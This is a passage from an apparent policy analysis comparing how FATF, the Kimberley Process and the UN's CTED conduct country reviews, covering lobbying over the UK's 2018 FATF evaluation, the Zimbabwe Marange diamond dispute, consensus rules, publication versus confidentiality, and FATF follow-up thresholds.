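The best-documented case is the UK's 2018 evaluation. *FATF Dilutes Criticism of UK Anti-Money Laundering Efforts in Final Report*, Couvée's article for a trade news service, compared a leaked draft of the evaluation with the published version. The final report left out three passages from the draft. One questioned whether British fines deterred firms, given the systemic failings at some large multinationals over the previous decade. Another recommended that the financial regulator examine a wider range of firms more regularly. The third called for an independent review of how the UK's financial intelligence unit passed leads to investigators.

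The ratings were the same in both versions, with four outcomes high, four substantial and three moderate. They were the best ratings among the 60 countries evaluated by then under the 2013 methodology. FATF also kept some harsh criticism, including its "serious concern" about the intelligence unit's lack of staff and technology.

The comparison shows that the criticisms disappeared, but not why. Couvée concluded that British officials had lobbied successfully. Tom Keatinge of RUSI agreed, saying they had "figured out how to play the game". But the procedure invites governments to challenge a draft, and the assessors might have dropped a point because Britain showed that it was wrong. An unnamed person who attended the Plenary made a more serious allegation, that British officials had earlier persuaded colleagues to raise three ratings from substantial to high. If so, the UK originally had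 only one high rating. The leaked draft cannot confirm this because it already contained the higher ratings.

Other accounts are broader and harder to check. In *Shades of (in)formality*, a doctoral thesis based on 21 interviews, Rodriguez Toribio (2022) writes that countries can renegotiate their ratings several times in informal meetings before the Plenary. Some of this is the official procedure, which includes two rounds of comments and a face-to-face meeting. But a national delegate and an accredited assessor told her that members had sometimes changed ratings after bargaining over matters unrelated to money laundering.

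Two people with direct experience of the system described vote-trading, but their accounts do not identify a country, a rating or what anyone received in return. The interviews also took place in 2020, before the present procedures. Rodriguez Toribio also found that weaker members had wanted independent professionals to carry out the evaluations, while powerful members preferred to keep national officials. She attributes this to the influence powerful states gain from informal dealings. Her explanation is plausible, though those states could also have objected to the cost of a permanent staff.

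The most specific allegation of bargaining concerns public listing. *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* (Lin, 2019) describes "horse-trading" over Pakistan in June 2019. India, with American and British support, wanted FATF to blacklist Pakistan. Pakistan avoided this after winning the backing of Turkey, China and Malaysia.

This is weak evidence about ratings, because consensus has the opposite effect in listing decisions. FATF can issue a public statement against a country only by consensus, so a few allies can protect the country by refusing to agree. In a debate on a rating, the same allies could not secure an upgrade if other members held firm. They could only block a downgrade, which the Plenary is less likely to be considering.

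### What the review after the Plenary can correct

After a report is adopted, the FATF Secretariat sends it to members, observers and regional bodies, who have two weeks to raise any serious problem. The review goes further only if at least two of them, not counting the assessed country, identify the same specific concern. At least one of them must have taken part in adopting the report. If the co-chairs then decide that the concern appears serious enough, the working group considers it and can refer it to the Plenary, which decides what to do.

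FATF reserves this procedure for faults that could damage its credibility, such as ratings that clearly contradict the analysis, a serious misreading of the standards, systematic misuse of an important part of the methodology, or credit for laws that were not in force. A government cannot use the procedure to appeal a rating simply because it thinks the rating is too low.

The procedure matters most for the regional bodies, whose members might be tempted to judge their neighbours leniently. These bodies cannot publish a disputed report until FATF says the review is complete. A regional body that gave a country a good rating for a law still before parliament would therefore risk having to reopen the report.

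But the check works best against careless favours, where negotiators raise a rating but leave the critical analysis in place, so a reader can see the contradiction. If they also soften the analysis, the report is consistent again and the reviewers have much less to object to. The deletions from the British report would probably have survived such a review, since no rating visibly depended on the missing sentences.

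### Consensus in the Kimberley Process and the UN committee

The Kimberley Process also decides by consensus, but its rule protects the country under review. A visiting team can report serious failings without anyone's permission, but the Process as a whole can find the country non-compliant only if governments agree. In practice, a single participant can block that finding. If members cannot agree, the scheme's founding document requires the chair to hold consultations but does not provide for a vote to end the deadlock.

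The Process can still act quickly when a country has no plausible defence, as it did in 2004 against the Republic of Congo. The rule causes the most trouble when the country has allies or its diamonds are valuable to other members, as the long deadlock over Zimbabwe showed. In such a case, the team's findings may remain unchanged, but they have no official effect.

The Counter-Terrorism Committee, which adopts CTED's reports, works by consensus like the Security Council's other subsidiary bodies, so any one of its 15 members can delay a report by withholding agreement. The experts' text becomes the committee's report only when the members accept it, so it lacks the kind of protection a FATF draft has. CTED may have to accept weaker wording to get a report adopted.

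The arrangement also favours states that sit on the committee. A permanent member of the Council can always take part in negotiating the report on its own territory, and an elected member can do so during its two-year term. Most states have no seat and depend on committee members to argue for changes to their reports. Because the committee negotiates in private, outsiders cannot tell how often members use this power.

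### Protecting the experts' findings

FATF's rule protects the experts best of the three, because disagreement among governments leaves the draft unchanged. In the Kimberley Process, disagreement prevents a finding from taking effect, and in the UN committee it delays the report. The rules for a new review should therefore state what happens when members cannot agree, because a requirement for "consensus" alone could either protect the experts' findings or block them.

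FATF's rule protects mistaken findings as well as correct ones. Suppose the assessors overlook a set of prosecutions and rate a country too low. If consensus meant unanimity, one hostile government could block the correction even if every other member wanted it. MONEYVAL avoids this by letting the chair discount an unsupported objection, but that gives one person a great deal of power. A new body could instead let a large majority, perhaps four-fifths of the members other than the reviewed state, overrule the experts if it gives written reasons based on the evidence.

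Protecting the draft in the Plenary also gives the assessed government more reason to lobby the assessors beforehand, because they can change a rating in earlier drafts privately and without any other government's consent. FATF has the assessors tell the Plenary about substantive changes they made in response to the outside reviewers. It should require the same for changes made at the assessed government's request, and publish a record of every rating change between drafts, with the reason. In the British case, the record would also need to include deleted criticisms, so that readers could see whether the assessors deleted the passage on fines because the government had produced better evidence or because it had objected.

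## The Marange diamond fields: a review that divided its members

In 2009 a Kimberley Process team reported that Zimbabwean officials were taking part in large-scale diamond smuggling and recommended that the country stop trading rough diamonds. Member governments could not agree to suspend Zimbabwe, and they argued about the Marange diamond fields for two more years. *From laggard to leader?* (Merket and Weenink, 2023) describes the dispute as the scheme's biggest crisis since its launch. Merket and Weenink write for IPIS, a Belgian research institute that belongs to the scheme's civil society coalition.

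### The diamond rush and the killings

The Marange fields cover about 80,000 hectares near Zimbabwe's border with Mozambique. After prospectors found diamonds there in 2006, 15,000 to 20,000 unlicensed diggers arrived, according to International Crisis Group's *Time to Rethink the Kimberley Process* (2010). Their digging was illegal, but the ruling party, ZANU-PF, declared the fields open to everyone. Smugglers paid more than the state trading company, so most of the stones left the country illegally.

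The government sent in the police, who made things worse. Merket and Weenink recount that officers took bribes from diggers, tortured or shot some who would not pay, and later ran digging gangs themselves. A Kimberley Process team visited in 2007 and concluded that Zimbabwe met the minimum requirements.

In October 2008 the army took over the fields with more than 800 soldiers. Human Rights Watch (2009) reported that over 200 people died in the first three weeks. Soldiers then organised their own digging gangs, some of which used forced labour and children. Zimbabwe's official exports of rough diamonds were only $26.7 million that year, less than before the rush, so the army had evidently not stopped the smuggling.

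### What the 2009 mission found

Reports from campaign groups led the Process to send a review mission from 30 June to 4 July 2009. The mission's ten members included officials from Liberia, Namibia and the United States, along with people from industry and civil society.

In AFP's *Zimbabwe Denies Marange Diamonds Allegations* (2009), Zimbabwe's mining secretary, Thankful Musukutwa, argued that the country had no conflict diamonds because it had no rebel army. He was correct that the term covers only stones that fund rebels.

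Cecilia Gardner, who represented the World Diamond Council on the team, said in *Report from Zimbabwe*, an article in the American jewellery trade magazine JCK, that the government had arranged every meeting and cooperated completely. Golan (2009) reports in *Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP* that team members nevertheless saw soldiers using civilians to dig illegally, and three soldiers overseeing diggers who were washing gravel for diamonds. They also heard first-hand accounts of killings and rapes, and saw victims' scars from dog bites.

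The team also found discrepancies in the figures for trade with the European Community and the United Arab Emirates. It found a gap of 205,845 carats for 2007 and one of 470,084 carats for 2008, equal to 59 per cent of production in 2008.

Smuggling happens in many diamond countries, but the team held Zimbabwe itself responsible because government bodies were involved. This finding did not depend on the definition of conflict diamonds, because the duty to control exports applies regardless of who profits from smuggled stones. The team recommended that Zimbabwe admit non-compliance and suspend itself voluntarily, and that members consider suspending it for at least six months.

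The team was less sure what to do about the violence. It denounced "unacceptable and horrific violence against civilians by authorities" in its interim report, quoted in the Mail & Guardian's *Watchdog slams abuse at Zim diamond mines* (2009). But Gardner said the team was "not competent" to address human rights allegations because they were outside its expertise.

### A work plan in place of suspension

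The plenary met that November in Swakopmund, Namibia. It accepted that there were "credible indications of significant non-compliance", but could not reach consensus on suspending Zimbabwe. Members instead adopted a Joint Work Plan negotiated with Zimbabwe, and required a monitor to approve all exports from Marange. Zimbabwe's two other diamond mines could continue to export, whereas the scheme's earlier embargoes had covered whole countries.

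The Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision* includes the 12-item plan. Zimbabwe promised to bring in investors to run fenced mines, license small-scale diggers, tighten controls at the border with Mozambique and withdraw its soldiers as the investors installed their own security. An independent auditor was to find out by March 2010 what had happened to the diamonds mined since 2007. The monitor would inspect and certify every shipment, visit at least once a month and have "unhindered access".

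The plan had two weaknesses. Zimbabwe had to agree to the choice of monitor, so it could veto the person who would inspect it. And none of the 12 items required anyone to investigate the killings, so the government could carry out the whole plan without prosecuting any soldiers. Human Rights Watch called on the industry and consumers to boycott the stones.

### The monitor and the arrested witness

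The Process chose Abbey Chikane, its founding chair, a South African. He first visited in March 2010, and by June he had concluded that Zimbabwe met the minimum requirements. Campaigners said he had concentrated on Mbada and Canadile, two new joint ventures between the state mining company and foreign investors, and neglected the rest of the fields. According to a civil society statement published by Global Witness, the technical controls installed inside company compounds covered 3 per cent of the area.

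Farai Maguwu, who ran a Zimbabwean research group, met Chikane to give him evidence of abuses by the army. Shortly afterwards the authorities arrested Maguwu for allegedly giving the monitor false information. He spent about a month in prison before his release on bail on 12 July, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October. His case must have made other witnesses hesitate to talk to the monitor.

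### The 2010 compromise

Chikane's report reached a meeting of members in Israel in June 2010. Most African governments, India, China and Russia wanted exports to resume. They could cite the monitor's conclusion, the two companies' controls and a definition that did not cover Marange. Zimbabwe also needed the money badly. The Movement for Democratic Change, ZANU-PF's rival and partner in a unity government, later joined ZANU-PF in urging the West to give way. This made it harder to dismiss the request as a favour to President Mugabe's circle.

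The United States, Canada and Australia refused. They disputed Chikane's report, saying it gave an incomplete picture of the area. Civil society groups agreed and added that the government had not tried to hold anyone responsible for the violence. International Crisis Group found that both companies' boards included people with close ties to ZANU-PF and almost nobody with experience of diamond mining. Exports through official channels could therefore enrich the people behind the smuggling.

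The diamond industry mostly wanted a settlement. The president of the World Diamond Council publicly called for Maguwu's release, but Golan (2010) writes that heavy pressure from the industry pushed a minority of governments to accept a compromise. Members and Zimbabwe reached the compromise on 15 July in St Petersburg, three days after Maguwu left prison. Merket and Weenink write that his release helped the talks, so Zimbabwe gained some goodwill by ending an unjust imprisonment.

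The deal allowed two supervised exports of recently mined stones. In return, Zimbabwe had to permit an audit of its stockpile, receive another review mission and accept a local civil society representative to assist the monitor. At the first auction, in August, buyers took 900,000 carats worth an estimated $46 million, and one company from Surat, India's diamond-cutting centre, bought 83 per cent of the stones. The dealer Martin Rapaport urged members of his trading network to boycott the stones, and two European banks later refused to finance the trade. The government easily found other buyers, and Zimbabwe's official exports rose from $28.9 million in 2009 to $320.2 million in 2010.

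### Two accounts of the August mission

The new review mission went to Zimbabwe that August, and its members could not agree on what they had seen. They included a World Diamond Council representative, critics from Global Witness and a Liberian group, and Kennedy Hamutenya of Namibia, who had threatened to withdraw his country from the scheme if Marange exports did not resume.

Ian Smillie, a Canadian campaigner who had helped to create the scheme and left it in 2009, was not on the mission. In comments published by JCK, he said that secret police had followed the team everywhere and that the mining minister had insulted its members. He also said that Zimbabwe had not completed the stockpile audit and that the minister seemed to think he could choose the civil society representative himself. Members from outside the campaign groups told the magazine that the "shadowing" was minor.

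The other version comes from a draft press release titled "Zimbabwe is On the Right Track", which appeared briefly online after several members had objected to it. According to the summary in *KP in a Concealed PR* (Golan, 2010), the team had split into groups, hired a small aircraft to search for illegal digging and checked border posts. It found no evidence of recent abuses. The army had left the mining companies' concessions, and the number of soldiers in the wider area had fallen from 1,400 to about 500. Community leaders and campaign groups said local people were safer. The draft acknowledged that the audit was missing.

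Both versions may be largely accurate. A team can find real improvement even when police follow it around, but it learns little about the rest of the fields from conditions inside the companies' fences. The final report praised the two companies and warned of continued smuggling by soldiers and illegal gangs. Civil society groups said it left out continuing abuses by the police and army. The team's finding of no recent abuse is weaker evidence because Maguwu had gone to prison two months earlier for talking to the monitor.

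### Rival rulings and the Kinshasa decision

The November 2010 plenary could not agree on what to do next. Later that month, Chikane reportedly returned to Zimbabwe to certify more diamonds, although the Process had not authorised this, according to Global Witness' *Industry must refuse Zimbabwe diamonds certified by rogue monitor* (2010).

Meanwhile, the scheme's monitoring group drafted an agreement allowing the two companies to export unless violence returned, in which case the Process could stop the exports. Zimbabwe disliked this "violence clause". The chair for 2010, Boaz Hirsch of Israel, declared the agreement ratified in January 2011 because nobody had objected in time. His successor, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo, then announced that Namibia had objected, though nobody recalled receiving its email, as JCK (2011) reports.

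On 19 March, Yamba approved exports on his own authority. The European Union official who chaired the monitoring group replied that members had reached no consensus, and the United States said it would still treat the stones as non-compliant. Traders could not tell whose ruling applied. Yamba approved exports again at a meeting in June, and civil society representatives walked out. Human Rights Watch (2011) objected that his decision required neither monitoring for abuses nor proof of compliance. The World Diamond Council asked its members to avoid Marange stones until the Process decided.

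The Kinshasa plenary ended the deadlock on 1 November 2011. According to NewsDay's *KP okays Marange diamonds* (2011), the European Union brokered the deal after the United States signalled it would soften its position. Mbada and Marange Resources (formerly Canadile) could export immediately, with no violence clause. Other companies needed approval from a team of Chikane and Mark Van Bockstael, who came from the industry.

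An industry leader called the deal "a real milestone", according to Diamond World. The campaigner Alfred Brownell, quoted by Global Witness, said the Process had "effectively given up on Zimbabwe". Civil society groups had boycotted the plenary, and Global Witness left the Process a month later. The next plenary lifted the remaining special measures, and Zimbabwe's diamond exports reached $741 million in 2012.

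The new team's *Compliance Verification Report* (Chikane and Van Bockstael, 2012) describes inspection visits to a mine run by the Diamond Mining Corporation. At the ministry's invitation, the team examined the fences, cameras, processing plant and vault. They also used the company's own valuation to check whether the stones had the mix of sizes, colours and qualities typical of Marange. They found the operation "fully KPCS compliant". Their programme included a settlement for displaced families but no meeting with civil society groups. This was a reasonable inspection of the mine's security, but it could not establish whether soldiers were still smuggling stones from elsewhere in the fields.

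### Why the members could not settle it

The narrow definition explains less of the failure than its critics suggest. The Process had removed the Republic of Congo for failing to control its exports, and it could have suspended Zimbabwe on the same ground without showing that any rebel had profited. International Crisis Group's argument that the scheme had no legal basis for banning the diamonds gives too little weight to the team's finding that officials had taken part in smuggling. The definition did more damage afterwards, because it let Zimbabwe treat smuggling as the only legitimate subject and resist any condition linked to violence.

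The consensus rule worked against each side at different times. In 2009 it prevented a suspension. But once members had agreed to restrict Marange exports, it kept those restrictions in place against the wishes of most African governments, India, China and Russia. A majority vote might well have ended the restrictions sooner. Critics who wanted to abolish the veto because it protected Zimbabwe would also have lost their own best means of keeping the restrictions in 2010. The rule failed when a chair ignored it and nobody had the power to overrule him.

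The monitor, Chikane, had too many jobs. He certified individual shipments, reported on the whole work plan and became the main source for governments that wanted to end the restrictions. The decision that created his post did not say when his authority to certify would end, which made the dispute of November 2010 possible. Giving these jobs to different people and setting an end date for the authority to certify would have been better.

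All the reviewers also depended on Zimbabwe for access to Marange, which the government had declared a protected area in 2007. The 2009 team showed that determined visitors could still learn a lot in five days, but nobody could do much for the witnesses after the visitors left. If the work plan had automatically suspended exports whenever the authorities arrested someone for speaking to the monitor, Zimbabwe would have had a strong financial reason not to arrest Maguwu.

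The pressure probably did some good. Several members of the August 2010 mission thought conditions had improved substantially, and one credited the Process for this. But campaigners continued to report torture and killings after the restrictions ended, and from 2016 they increasingly blamed the mining companies' private guards.

### The 2022 visit

The next review visit took place from 15 to 21 May 2022. It was the first since August 2010, according to Merket and Weenink, and so almost seven years overdue. To prepare, Zimbabwe had set up a task force of officials, companies and civil society groups, and assessed its own controls that spring. The self-assessment was mostly positive but reported that illegal mining and cross-border smuggling continued.

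The team checked the state mining company, the Murowa mine, the state trading company and exit points such as Harare's airport, according to the state miner's chief executive in Mining Zimbabwe's *Diamond sector commends KP review process*. The team found that Zimbabwe met the minimum requirements and praised the country's improved relations with civil society.

That verdict covered much less than the one in 2009. Standard review visits do not investigate illegal mining, smuggling or human rights, because participants consider them outside the scheme's scope. Merket and Weenink add that a visit planned and led by the government could not investigate them impartially anyway. In January 2022, *Rapaport Magazine* had reported that guards, and sometimes police and soldiers, were brutally punishing diggers who did not pay for protection. A year later Shamiso Mtisi, of a Zimbabwean environmental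 law group, said the human rights situation had improved significantly. Maguwu said reports of dog bites were still coming in and nobody was prosecuting those responsible.

Local people had trouble reaching foreign visitors. Later in 2022, when the government invited the World Diamond Council to see its progress at Marange, communities planned demonstrations about poor services and the needs of displaced families, but the police banned them. A new review body could require private meetings with groups that the host has not chosen, and report whether those meetings took place.

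Zimbabwe chaired the Kimberley Process in 2023. Its bid had met hardly any resistance, partly because members had received no advance notice of it.

### Efforts to change the definition

In 2019 and 2022, members tried and failed to widen the definition of conflict diamonds. In May 2025, African producers proposed adding violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state groups. That wording might have covered attacks by company guards at Marange, but it would not have covered the army's killings in 2008.

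The proposal failed at the Dubai plenary that November, as JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) describes. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine insisted that the definition include violence by "state actors". African governments said this would infringe their sovereignty. Russia's war in Ukraine had hardened positions, because the wider wording could apply to Russian diamonds. Merket told the magazine that the EU would never accept a new definition that certified those stones as conflict-free.

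The chair, from the United Arab Emirates, said that 30 countries supported the African text and blamed a "very small minority" for blocking it. Civil society groups rejected that account. Their coordinator said in the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) that "vetoes came from all sides". He also warned that a new definition would not be enough, because governments could veto any decision to apply it to particular diamonds. He was probably right, since Zimbabwe's allies could still have blocked the use of the broad version if it had existed in 2009.

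The industry tried again to change the definition in New Delhi in 2026. On 30 November, Ronnie VanderLinden, the World Diamond Council's president, asked members to decide immediately instead of holding three more years of talks, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. When the plenary closed on 4 December, members had agreed on the secretariat's funding and on Armenia as chair for 2028, but not on the definition. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that VanderLinden said the Council would ask Ghana, which chairs the Process in 2027, to take it up again.

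## Publishing reports or keeping them confidential

The Kimberley Process kept its 2009 report on Marange confidential. That December the diamond dealer Martin Rapaport wrote to the World Diamond Council, which had taken part in the review mission, to complain that it had told the trade neither what the mission found nor that Marange stones had already reached the cutting centres with Kimberley certificates. Smillie (2010) quotes the letter in *Paddles for Kimberley* while arguing that the scheme should make its reports public.

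The three systems give different people access to their reports:

| | FATF | Kimberley Process | CTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drafts** | Assessed country, members, observers | Reviewed country, chair of the scheme | Visited state, Committee |
| **Final report** | Everyone | Members of the scheme | Visited state, Committee; UN partners unless the state objects |
| **What the public gets** | Full report and short summary | Sometimes a summary | Nothing, unless the state publishes |

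### What each system releases

FATF publishes its finished evaluation reports but keeps the country's answers, the assessors' drafts and other governments' comments confidential unless both FATF and the country agree to release them. It ordinarily publishes a report within six weeks of adopting it, if nobody raises concerns in the quality review. The Secretariat also prepares a press release and a short summary in plain English. The country can review these, but the Secretariat has the final say on their wording, which is sensible because far more people will read the summary than the full report.

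Governments have little freedom to block publication, because FATF treats blocking it as a reason for ICRG review. The threat of review is weaker for small, poor countries, because the ICRG gives priority to FATF members, rich countries and those with larger financial sectors. Under FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023), the regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank should in principle follow the same or similar procedures.

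FATF publishes less about what countries do after their evaluations. For countries with weaker results, experts analyse progress and FATF publishes the analysis. Countries with better results assess their own progress on the priority fixes, and FATF sends the assessments to its members but does not publish them. Under the October 2024 criteria, Türkiye's eight moderate ratings for effectiveness would put it in the weaker group, while Malaysia and Canada, with five each, would assess themselves. The public might never see Malaysia's account of whether it had increased convictions unless Malaysia posted it on its own website.

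The Kimberley Process was originally meant to be more open. According to Smillie, an early draft of its founding document said the scheme would be credible only with arrangements for transparency and accountability. The final version covered only information that participants would share with each other. The scheme puts review reports on a website for members and sometimes posts a summary on its public site. Benson, writing about a decade after Smillie, says that recommendations almost never become public unless the plenary includes them in its closing communiqué.

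Even when the communiqué mentions a report, readers may learn little about it. After its Johannesburg plenary, the Kimberley Process (2013) announced that members had accepted reports on Lebanon, Switzerland, the United States and Vietnam. It asked the monitoring group to follow up on the recommendations within six months, but did not state them in that entry. The scheme's report to the General Assembly, published by the United Nations, gave only the number of visits and missions in its passage on monitoring that year. The Kimberley Process' *Working Groups* lists four public summaries of the monitoring group's teleconferences, the latest from March 2013.

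The scheme has been more willing to publicise late paperwork. The KP Civil Society Coalition's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015) notes that the scheme has used its public website to announce long delays in submitting statistics and annual reports. A government could therefore receive more official publicity for submitting a report late than for having weak controls at its mines.

CTED sends its adopted report to the visited state, which has 30 days to name any passages it wants to withhold from UN partners. The Security Council has told CTED to share its assessments with the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and other UN agencies, subject to these requests. CTED explains that agencies that joined the visit can attend the presentation of the preliminary findings. Withholding a passage therefore mainly affects agencies that did not attend.

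The visited state may publish its report, as Hungary did after removing some passages. But governments with embarrassing reports have the least reason to publish them, so the published reports probably give too favourable a picture of states in general.

### What publication adds

Publishing a report lets readers check the reviewers as well as the country. Outsiders could see the reference to Hungary's non-existent "Customs Committee" only because Hungary released its report. Publication also let Levi, Reuter and Halliday discover how inconsistently evaluators had chosen their crime figures.

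Kimberley reviewers face much less of this scrutiny. Smillie describes a nine-member team in Guinea that spent less than two hours outside the capital and took more than a year to finish its report. The team could learn little from such a visit about whether the country controlled its diamond mines. A diamond buyer who knew only that a team had visited Guinea might have been reassured.

Other governments can also compare reports, and Kimberley members can do so even if the reports are not published. But a government that expects its own review soon has little reason to complain that another country's review was superficial. Outside readers can complain without risking a harsher report on their own country. They still cannot see what reviewers removed from a draft, which is why the changes to Britain's FATF evaluation became known only through a leak.

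Buyers and banks also need to see the findings before they can react to them. Rapaport's complaint was reasonable, because a trader who wanted to avoid Marange stones had no official account of the problem. The trade press partly filled the gap by reporting the mission's findings in 2009, but the stones still sold easily at the first supervised auction the following August. Some buyers evidently knew about the abuses and bought anyway, so publication would probably have helped careful buyers more than it hurt sales.

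Publicity can also put pressure on a government at home. In 2006 campaign groups published reports on diamond fraud in Brazil and on Venezuela's failure to follow the scheme's rules. Brazil stopped exporting rough diamonds for six months, carried out a high-profile criminal investigation and tightened its controls, according to the KP Civil Society Coalition. A Kimberley team did not visit Venezuela until October 2008. Venezuela then promised to halt production and trade, but Smillie writes that both continued.

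This evidence is indirect, since campaigners wrote the reports and the two countries had different problems. Still, it suggests that publicity works best where investigators or officials are willing to act on it. A confidential review system may also depend on outsiders to publish the facts that make its members pay attention.

### What confidentiality protects

Supporters of confidentiality say that officials and reviewers speak more openly in private. Benson makes this case for the Kimberley Process, adding that its aim is to get results and "not simply to name and shame". Smillie reports that governments put it more bluntly, saying they would not submit to full scrutiny if others could publish their shortcomings.

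Smillie replied that insiders could already see most of the weaknesses, and that secrecy mainly hid the scheme's failure to act on its own recommendations. He was right about the second point. The first is less convincing, because weaknesses familiar to diamond officials may be news to voters, whom governments have more reason to fear.

The 2009 mission to Zimbabwe is some evidence that confidentiality encourages candour, since its members wrote for a restricted readership and bluntly recommended suspension. But FATF also publishes severe criticism, as it did of Britain's financial intelligence unit. Nobody can tell how much more its assessors would write, or officials would tell them, if the reports were confidential. FATF's approach at least avoids making everything public or everything confidential, because officials can speak in confidential interviews even though the conclusions will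 be published.

Governments can be wrong about the harm that openness will cause. During the Kimberley negotiations, Russia classified its diamond production figures as a state secret and said it would not join a scheme that exposed them. Other governments cited commercial sensitivity, and some worried that the public would be confused if the scheme's figures differed from those of customs agencies. By 2004 even Russia had agreed to submit its data, though at first only participants could see the figures. The scheme later published much of the data, and Smillie saw no apparent ill effect.

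That history also partly supports the cautious governments. Russia might have stayed out if the scheme had required full publication in 2003, and an initial period of confidentiality gave members time to see that sharing data was safe. A new review body could also start with a confidential period, provided that members agree at the outset when it will end.

The need for consent is a stronger argument for confidentiality in some systems than in others. Kimberley Process members agreed in 2003 to a voluntary peer review, on the theory that a country under suspicion would want to clear its name, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Agrees to Peer Review*. But a confidential report cannot clear a country's name with buyers, so secrecy removes part of the reason to volunteer.

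CTED has a better case for confidentiality, since a state that expected bad publicity could decline the visit. FATF can insist on publication because staying out usually harms a country more than a critical report does. A body without that leverage should write publication into its founding agreement. Governments would find publication more attractive at that point, when each is also gaining access to reports on its rivals, than if they were asked to agree just before their own reviews.

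Security justifies withholding particular details in any of the three systems. A terrorist could use a list of border posts that cannot check passports against international databases, and a thief could use a description of a diamond vault. A report on how an AI company guards its models would raise the same problem. But most findings contain nothing so sensitive. Hungary did not remove the passage saying that its border officers lacked access to INTERPOL's network, so its government evidently thought even that weakness was safe to reveal in general terms.

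### Do governments fight harder over public wording?

The best evidence that they do comes from the annual UN resolution on the Kimberley Process. In 2009 the scheme's members had spent months arguing about Zimbabwe and Venezuela. When the chair circulated a draft resolution for the General Assembly, each country insisted on removing its own name, and China insisted on removing any mention of human rights. According to Smillie, the Assembly passed a text that mentioned none of these subjects, though several governments challenged the scheme's account during the debate.

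Zimbabwe removed its name from the public resolution but could not as easily remove the mission's findings from the confidential report. Keeping the report confidential did not prevent a fight over it. Smillie describes the mission itself as the subject of "debate and political manipulation", and members of the 2010 mission disagreed about what they had seen.

FATF's experience cannot settle the question. The cuts to Britain's evaluation are consistent with lobbying to avoid bad publicity. But ratings also bring deadlines and closer monitoring, so governments would have reason to contest them even if the report were confidential.

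Publishing reports probably makes governments argue harder, but keeping the full report secret can just shift the argument to whatever shorter text the public will see. Protecting a report that experts have already written is easier than negotiating a public statement from scratch, especially if members must agree by consensus.

### Options between secrecy and full publication

**Public summaries** protect witnesses' identities, commercial records and the details of security systems. But they leave out the evidence readers need to judge whether a favourable verdict follows from what the reviewers saw. If governments negotiate the summary, it may also omit the most important criticism. FATF publishes its full reports, so anyone can check the summaries against them. A body that publishes only a summary should have the reviewers write it and limit the reviewed state to correcting facts and identifying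 sensitive information.

**Redacted reports and annexes** can protect a few dangerous details while leaving the analysis intact. For example, reviewers could put the locations of weak border posts in a closed annex and still publish the finding that many posts lack a database connection. However, outsiders cannot check the hidden material, and a government that chooses its own redactions may remove embarrassing passages as well as sensitive ones. The review body's secretariat should therefore approve each redaction, mark where it occurs and give a general reason, so that readers can question large removals made on security grounds.

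**Delayed release** gives a government time to fix a weakness before criminals can read about it, and lets members finish their negotiations in private. If states agreed, CTED could publish each report with the state's nine-month progress report, so readers would see the response alongside the criticism. But outsiders can't correct an error or press for action while the report is new. With a two-year delay, the 2009 Marange report would have appeared in mid-2011, almost a year after the first supervised auction.

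**Publication by default** keeps information confidential only when someone can justify withholding it. Smillie proposed this for the Kimberley Process in June 2010. All annual reports, review reports and details of follow-up would go on the public website, and a working group would write criteria for exceptions and consider requests for confidentiality. Narrow criteria would keep relatively little from the public, but a vague exception for "national interests" could be used to hide almost anything.

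This last option is the best starting point for a new body, but the rule for deciding exceptions matters as much as the default. If members had to reach consensus before releasing a disputed passage, the reviewed state or one of its allies could keep it secret indefinitely. The body should instead publish the passage on a fixed date unless members agree to withhold it, and the reviewed state should have no vote. Members should also set an expiry date for every exception, because the need for secrecy can end, for example when a border post receives the database connection it lacked.

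## What follows a bad report

The ratings in a FATF evaluation largely determine how closely other governments watch the country afterwards. The lightest follow-up is a self-assessment, and the heaviest is a review by the International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), which can lead to public listing.

### FATF's three tracks

FATF calls the first two tracks regular and enhanced follow-up. A country stays in regular follow-up unless its ratings meet any of the conditions below.

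| Track | Ratings for laws | Ratings for results |
|---|---|---|
| **Enhanced follow-up** | Five or more partially compliant; or any non-compliant; or any of six core Recommendations partially compliant | Six or more moderate; or any low |
| **ICRG** | 15 or more partially compliant or non-compliant; or three or more of the six core Recommendations at those levels | Nine or more moderate or low, including at least two low; or six or more low |

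The six core Recommendations cover the offences of money laundering (3) and terrorist financing (5), sanctions against terrorists (6), checks on customers (10), record-keeping (11) and reports of suspicious transactions (20).

These thresholds come from the October 2024 procedures, so a government preparing for an evaluation should check them against the amendments FATF made in June 2026.

Canada narrowly stayed in regular follow-up under these thresholds. It was rated partially compliant on four Recommendations, none of them among the core six, and moderate on five outcomes. One more of either rating would have moved it to enhanced follow-up.

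In regular follow-up, the country judges whether it has fully, largely, partly or not addressed each key recommended action. Experts check any request for a better technical rating, but nobody analyses the country's claims about results. If the country reports that it has fully or largely addressed every action, the Plenary receives the report for information only. If it reports unfinished work, members discuss the report and can order an expert analysis. A government that overstates its progress may therefore avoid questions it would have faced had it reported accurately, at least until the next full evaluation.

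In enhanced follow-up, experts from other countries judge whether the country has fully or largely addressed each action. If they find that it has fallen short on any, the Plenary applies "enhanced measures". Within six months, a delegation visits ministers to find out whether they are committed to reform. If they are not, or if the country still has unfinished actions when it next reports, FATF issues a formal statement that the country does not sufficiently comply. The Plenary can then ask FATF's president to raise the question of suspending or ending the country's membership.

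### When one rating changes the track

Suppose a FATF member's laws are good enough not to trigger closer monitoring, but assessors rate its effectiveness substantial on two outcomes, moderate on eight and low on one. The country goes into enhanced follow-up but is not referred to the ICRG. Nine moderate or low ratings are enough for referral only if more than one of them is low.

If the assessors lower one of the moderate ratings to low, the country has seven moderate and two low ratings and meets an ICRG criterion. It then normally has one year instead of three to complete its key recommended actions, and it faces public listing if it fails.

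Türkiye had exactly these ratings in 2019. FATF put it on the grey list in October 2021 and removed it in June 2024.

The rule can also treat a country with better ratings overall more severely:

| Substantial | Moderate | Low | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | Enhanced follow-up |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | ICRG |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | Enhanced follow-up |

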